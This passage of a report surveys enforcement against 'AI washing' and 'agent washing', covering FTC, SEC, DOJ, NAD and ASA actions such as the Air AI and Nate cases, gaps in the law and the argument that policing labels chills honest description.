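According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI told customers that its software could hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes, take actions in more than 5,000 applications and do a full-time worker's job "without having to be trained, managed or motivated". A sales slide compared the software with an average human representative, described as taking holidays, burning out and costing $115,000 to replace.

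Some customers never received the software. The FTC alleged that for others, it often couldn't place calls, book appointments or take down an email address, and that customers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. One customer spent months trying to get it to answer questions about house plans for a building company. The software read aloud parts of the script that were meant to be private, hung up on people, and made up answers to questions the customer had not covered.

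If these allegations are accurate, the product may have been an agent that worked badly more than a fake one. A purely scripted bot can't make up an answer, so Air AI's software probably contained a language model and might have met a loose definition of "agent". The FTC did not have to decide whether the product was an agent, because anyone could check whether it booked appointments.

Air AI settled with the FTC in March 2026. The proposed judgment was $18 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants could not pay, leaving $50,000 for customers. The complaint alleged that the defendants took roughly $19 million from customers, who would therefore recover about a quarter of a cent per dollar. The proposed order also bans the company and its operators from selling business opportunities. Much of the case concerned false promises of income and refunds, so it is a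 weak precedent for judging whether the label "agent" is misleading.

### Claims made to other businesses

A tool's name can also describe something that doesn't exist. In May 2026 the FTC announced a case against three marketing companies over "Active Listening", an AI tool that supposedly detected relevant conversations through smart devices and used them to target ads. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the FTC alleged that there was no such tool and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers. The companies agreed to pay $930,000 in total.

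DLA Piper counted this as the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, presumably using a broader definition.

Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count concerned claims made to other businesses. Sellers need evidence for those claims too, but the FTC considers what the audience knows. A pitch that misleads a small shop owner might not mislead software engineers, who are more likely to ask what "agent" means.

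### Industry bodies

Advertisers also submit to voluntary review. In the United States, the National Advertising Division, part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, examines national advertising for accuracy. Its recommendations do not have the force of law, but Fleischaker notes that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can cite them. Protzmann, in *AI Washing and the Law*, who works there as an attorney, describes its objections to three companies' advertising:

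- Apple said that certain "Apple Intelligence" features were "Available Now" before it had released them.
- Microsoft based claims about Copilot's effect on productivity on what users perceived, not on objective data.
- Google's promotional material for Gemini implied smoother real-time performance than the product might consistently deliver.

These objections were about a date, a measurement and a demonstration, not about whether "Intelligence" or "Copilot" was a fair name. Hodge (2026), in *Criminally Overhyped*, reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung have been revising or retracting claims about AI products in response to the division's inquiries. Customers and shareholders have also sued Apple over the delayed features.

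The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) gives sellers similar advice in *AI as a marketing term*. Sellers may not say that a product contains AI just because they used an AI tool to develop it. They need good evidence to claim that their product outperforms products without AI, and they remain responsible for their claims even if another developer supplied the technology. This responsibility matters for AI agents because many sellers build them on another company's model. The ASA doesn't define AI, so it too would have to judge each ad by what the ad conveys.

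### Claims made to investors

In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used its clients' data to improve its AI's predictions of which companies were about to succeed. The SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI abilities it claimed, and the firm paid $225,000. Global Predictions paid $175,000 over claims that included being the "first regulated AI financial advisor". A regulator can check both "first" and "regulated". Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

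In April 2025 prosecutors criminally charged Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, he told investors that the app could complete purchases "without human intervention", except in some unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million. The SEC has filed a parallel civil case, and there appears to be no public plea or verdict in the criminal case.

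Saniger had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, so a vague statement that Nate "used AI" might have been defensible. The charges depend on the stronger claim that the software bought things by itself. A company would now probably sell such an app as a shopping agent, which makes Nate the closest existing case to a prosecution for agent washing.

### Agent washing as a disclosure violation

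A company can mislead investors about AI agents by overstating them or by leaving out their risks. *Agent Washing*, a memorandum by Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, explains how either could lead to liability.

Suppose the online shop with the scripted bot is a public company and tells investors that "AI agents run our customer support" and that its costs will therefore fall by a third. Investors could reasonably take this to mean that software handles most requests, and they would care because the cost forecast depends on it. If employees still answer most customers, the statement is false. The word "run" matters more here than "agent" because outsiders can check it against staffing records. If the shop later reports weak results from the project, shareholders can cite that report as evidence that the earlier statement was misleading.

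A company can mislead investors even when it accurately calls its software an agent. For example, it might boast of its productivity gains without mentioning that employees must approve every action, or that an attacker could hijack the software.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues advise companies to define "agent" internally before using the word in public. They also warn against marketing a system as autonomous if it needs a person's approval before it sends anything outside the company.

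The SEC does not appear to have brought a case over the word "agent" as of early December 2026. Its head of enforcement, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). But shareholders filed several lawsuits in 2026 accusing public companies of AI washing, Fleischaker reports.

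In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee made a nonbinding recommendation that companies define AI in their disclosures. A binding rule that also covered the term "agent" would make cases over misleading labels much easier to prove, because investors could check a company's products against its own definition.

### What these laws can't reach

Many AI labels are loose but not false. Tim Rosenberger of the Manhattan Institute, quoted by Hodge, says that most corporate claims about AI "have enough of a basis in fact to evade regulation". The refund system that asks a language model one question and then pays the customer is an agent under some published definitions. If a vendor cited one of them, the FTC would need evidence that ordinary buyers expected more.

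Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Washing*, surveyed the law in several jurisdictions, including Brazil, China, Europe and the United States, for the International Trademark Association. They concluded that existing rules were generally adequate but found no significant court precedent on AI washing. The rules may be adequate for false promises, which agencies have pursued successfully. Their adequacy for names that make no explicit promise is mostly assumed, because DoNotPay, Air AI and the two investment advisers all settled before a court could rule on their labels. The closest thing to such a ruling is the administrative judge's finding against Tesla, which concerned cars.

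Understated names are also hard to challenge because they don't exaggerate what a product can do. The FTC can still act when a seller omits a fact and the omission misleads buyers, so a company that hid its "assistant" program's ability to send emails unprompted could be liable.

The law is weakest where labels reach researchers and legislators, because advertising law mostly does not cover research and lobbying. The FTC's authority is limited to practices in commerce, and the FTC (2016) lists the precedents it uses to decide whether speech is commercial. A paper with "reasoning" in its title is not ordinarily an advertisement, but the FTC has authority over the claim if a company quotes the paper to sell a product. The criminal ban on knowingly lying to Congress does not cover choosing a flattering name for a technology.

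A company that called a simple film recommender "Super Intelligence" could defend the label by pointing out that US federal agencies now use it for all AI. The President's order did not change the law on deception, so the FTC could still argue that buyers understood the label to mean much more.

### Whether stricter policing would chill honest description

Critics of enforcement argue that it discourages accurate claims as well as false ones. Because "agent" has no settled meaning, an honest vendor can't be sure that using the word is legally safe. A large company can pay lawyers to review its website, but a start-up may say less about a good product, leaving customers without useful information.

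This concern has already influenced policy. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Inside Privacy. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing software could generate customer reviews. The head of its consumer-protection bureau, Christopher Mufarrige, said that the agency could not legally condemn a technology merely because someone might misuse it.

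But the Rytr case was mainly about what customers might do with a tool, while the DoNotPay and Air AI cases were about what sellers had promised. Holyoak and Ferguson dissented from the Rytr complaint, as GALA describes, but both supported the DoNotPay complaint. Months after cancelling the Rytr order, the FTC brought the "Active Listening" case. Sayyed (2026), commenting on the FTC's proposed AI policy statement for the think tank TechFreedom, also accepts that ordinary deception law applies when a company claims without evidence that its system replaces a lawyer or detects weapons.

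Enforcement can also help honest sellers. When the FTC (2025) sued Air AI, Mufarrige said false promises undermined legitimate businesses' adoption of AI. Prosecutors in the Nate case argued that such deception diverts money from genuine start-ups and makes investors sceptical of real breakthroughs. An honest vendor should already have the test results or usage records that the law requires, so keeping them usually adds little cost.

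This answer does not fully meet the objection, because the law gives sellers a reason to be vague. The label "AI agent" is less informative to buyers than "books appointments without supervision", but it carries less legal risk because it is harder for a regulator to test. More cases over specific promises could therefore lead sellers to use bare labels. Requiring sellers to state beside the name what the product does and when a person must step in would reduce that incentive. Whether sellers have become vaguer is unknown, but researchers could find out by comparing archived product pages from before and after the first cases in 2024.
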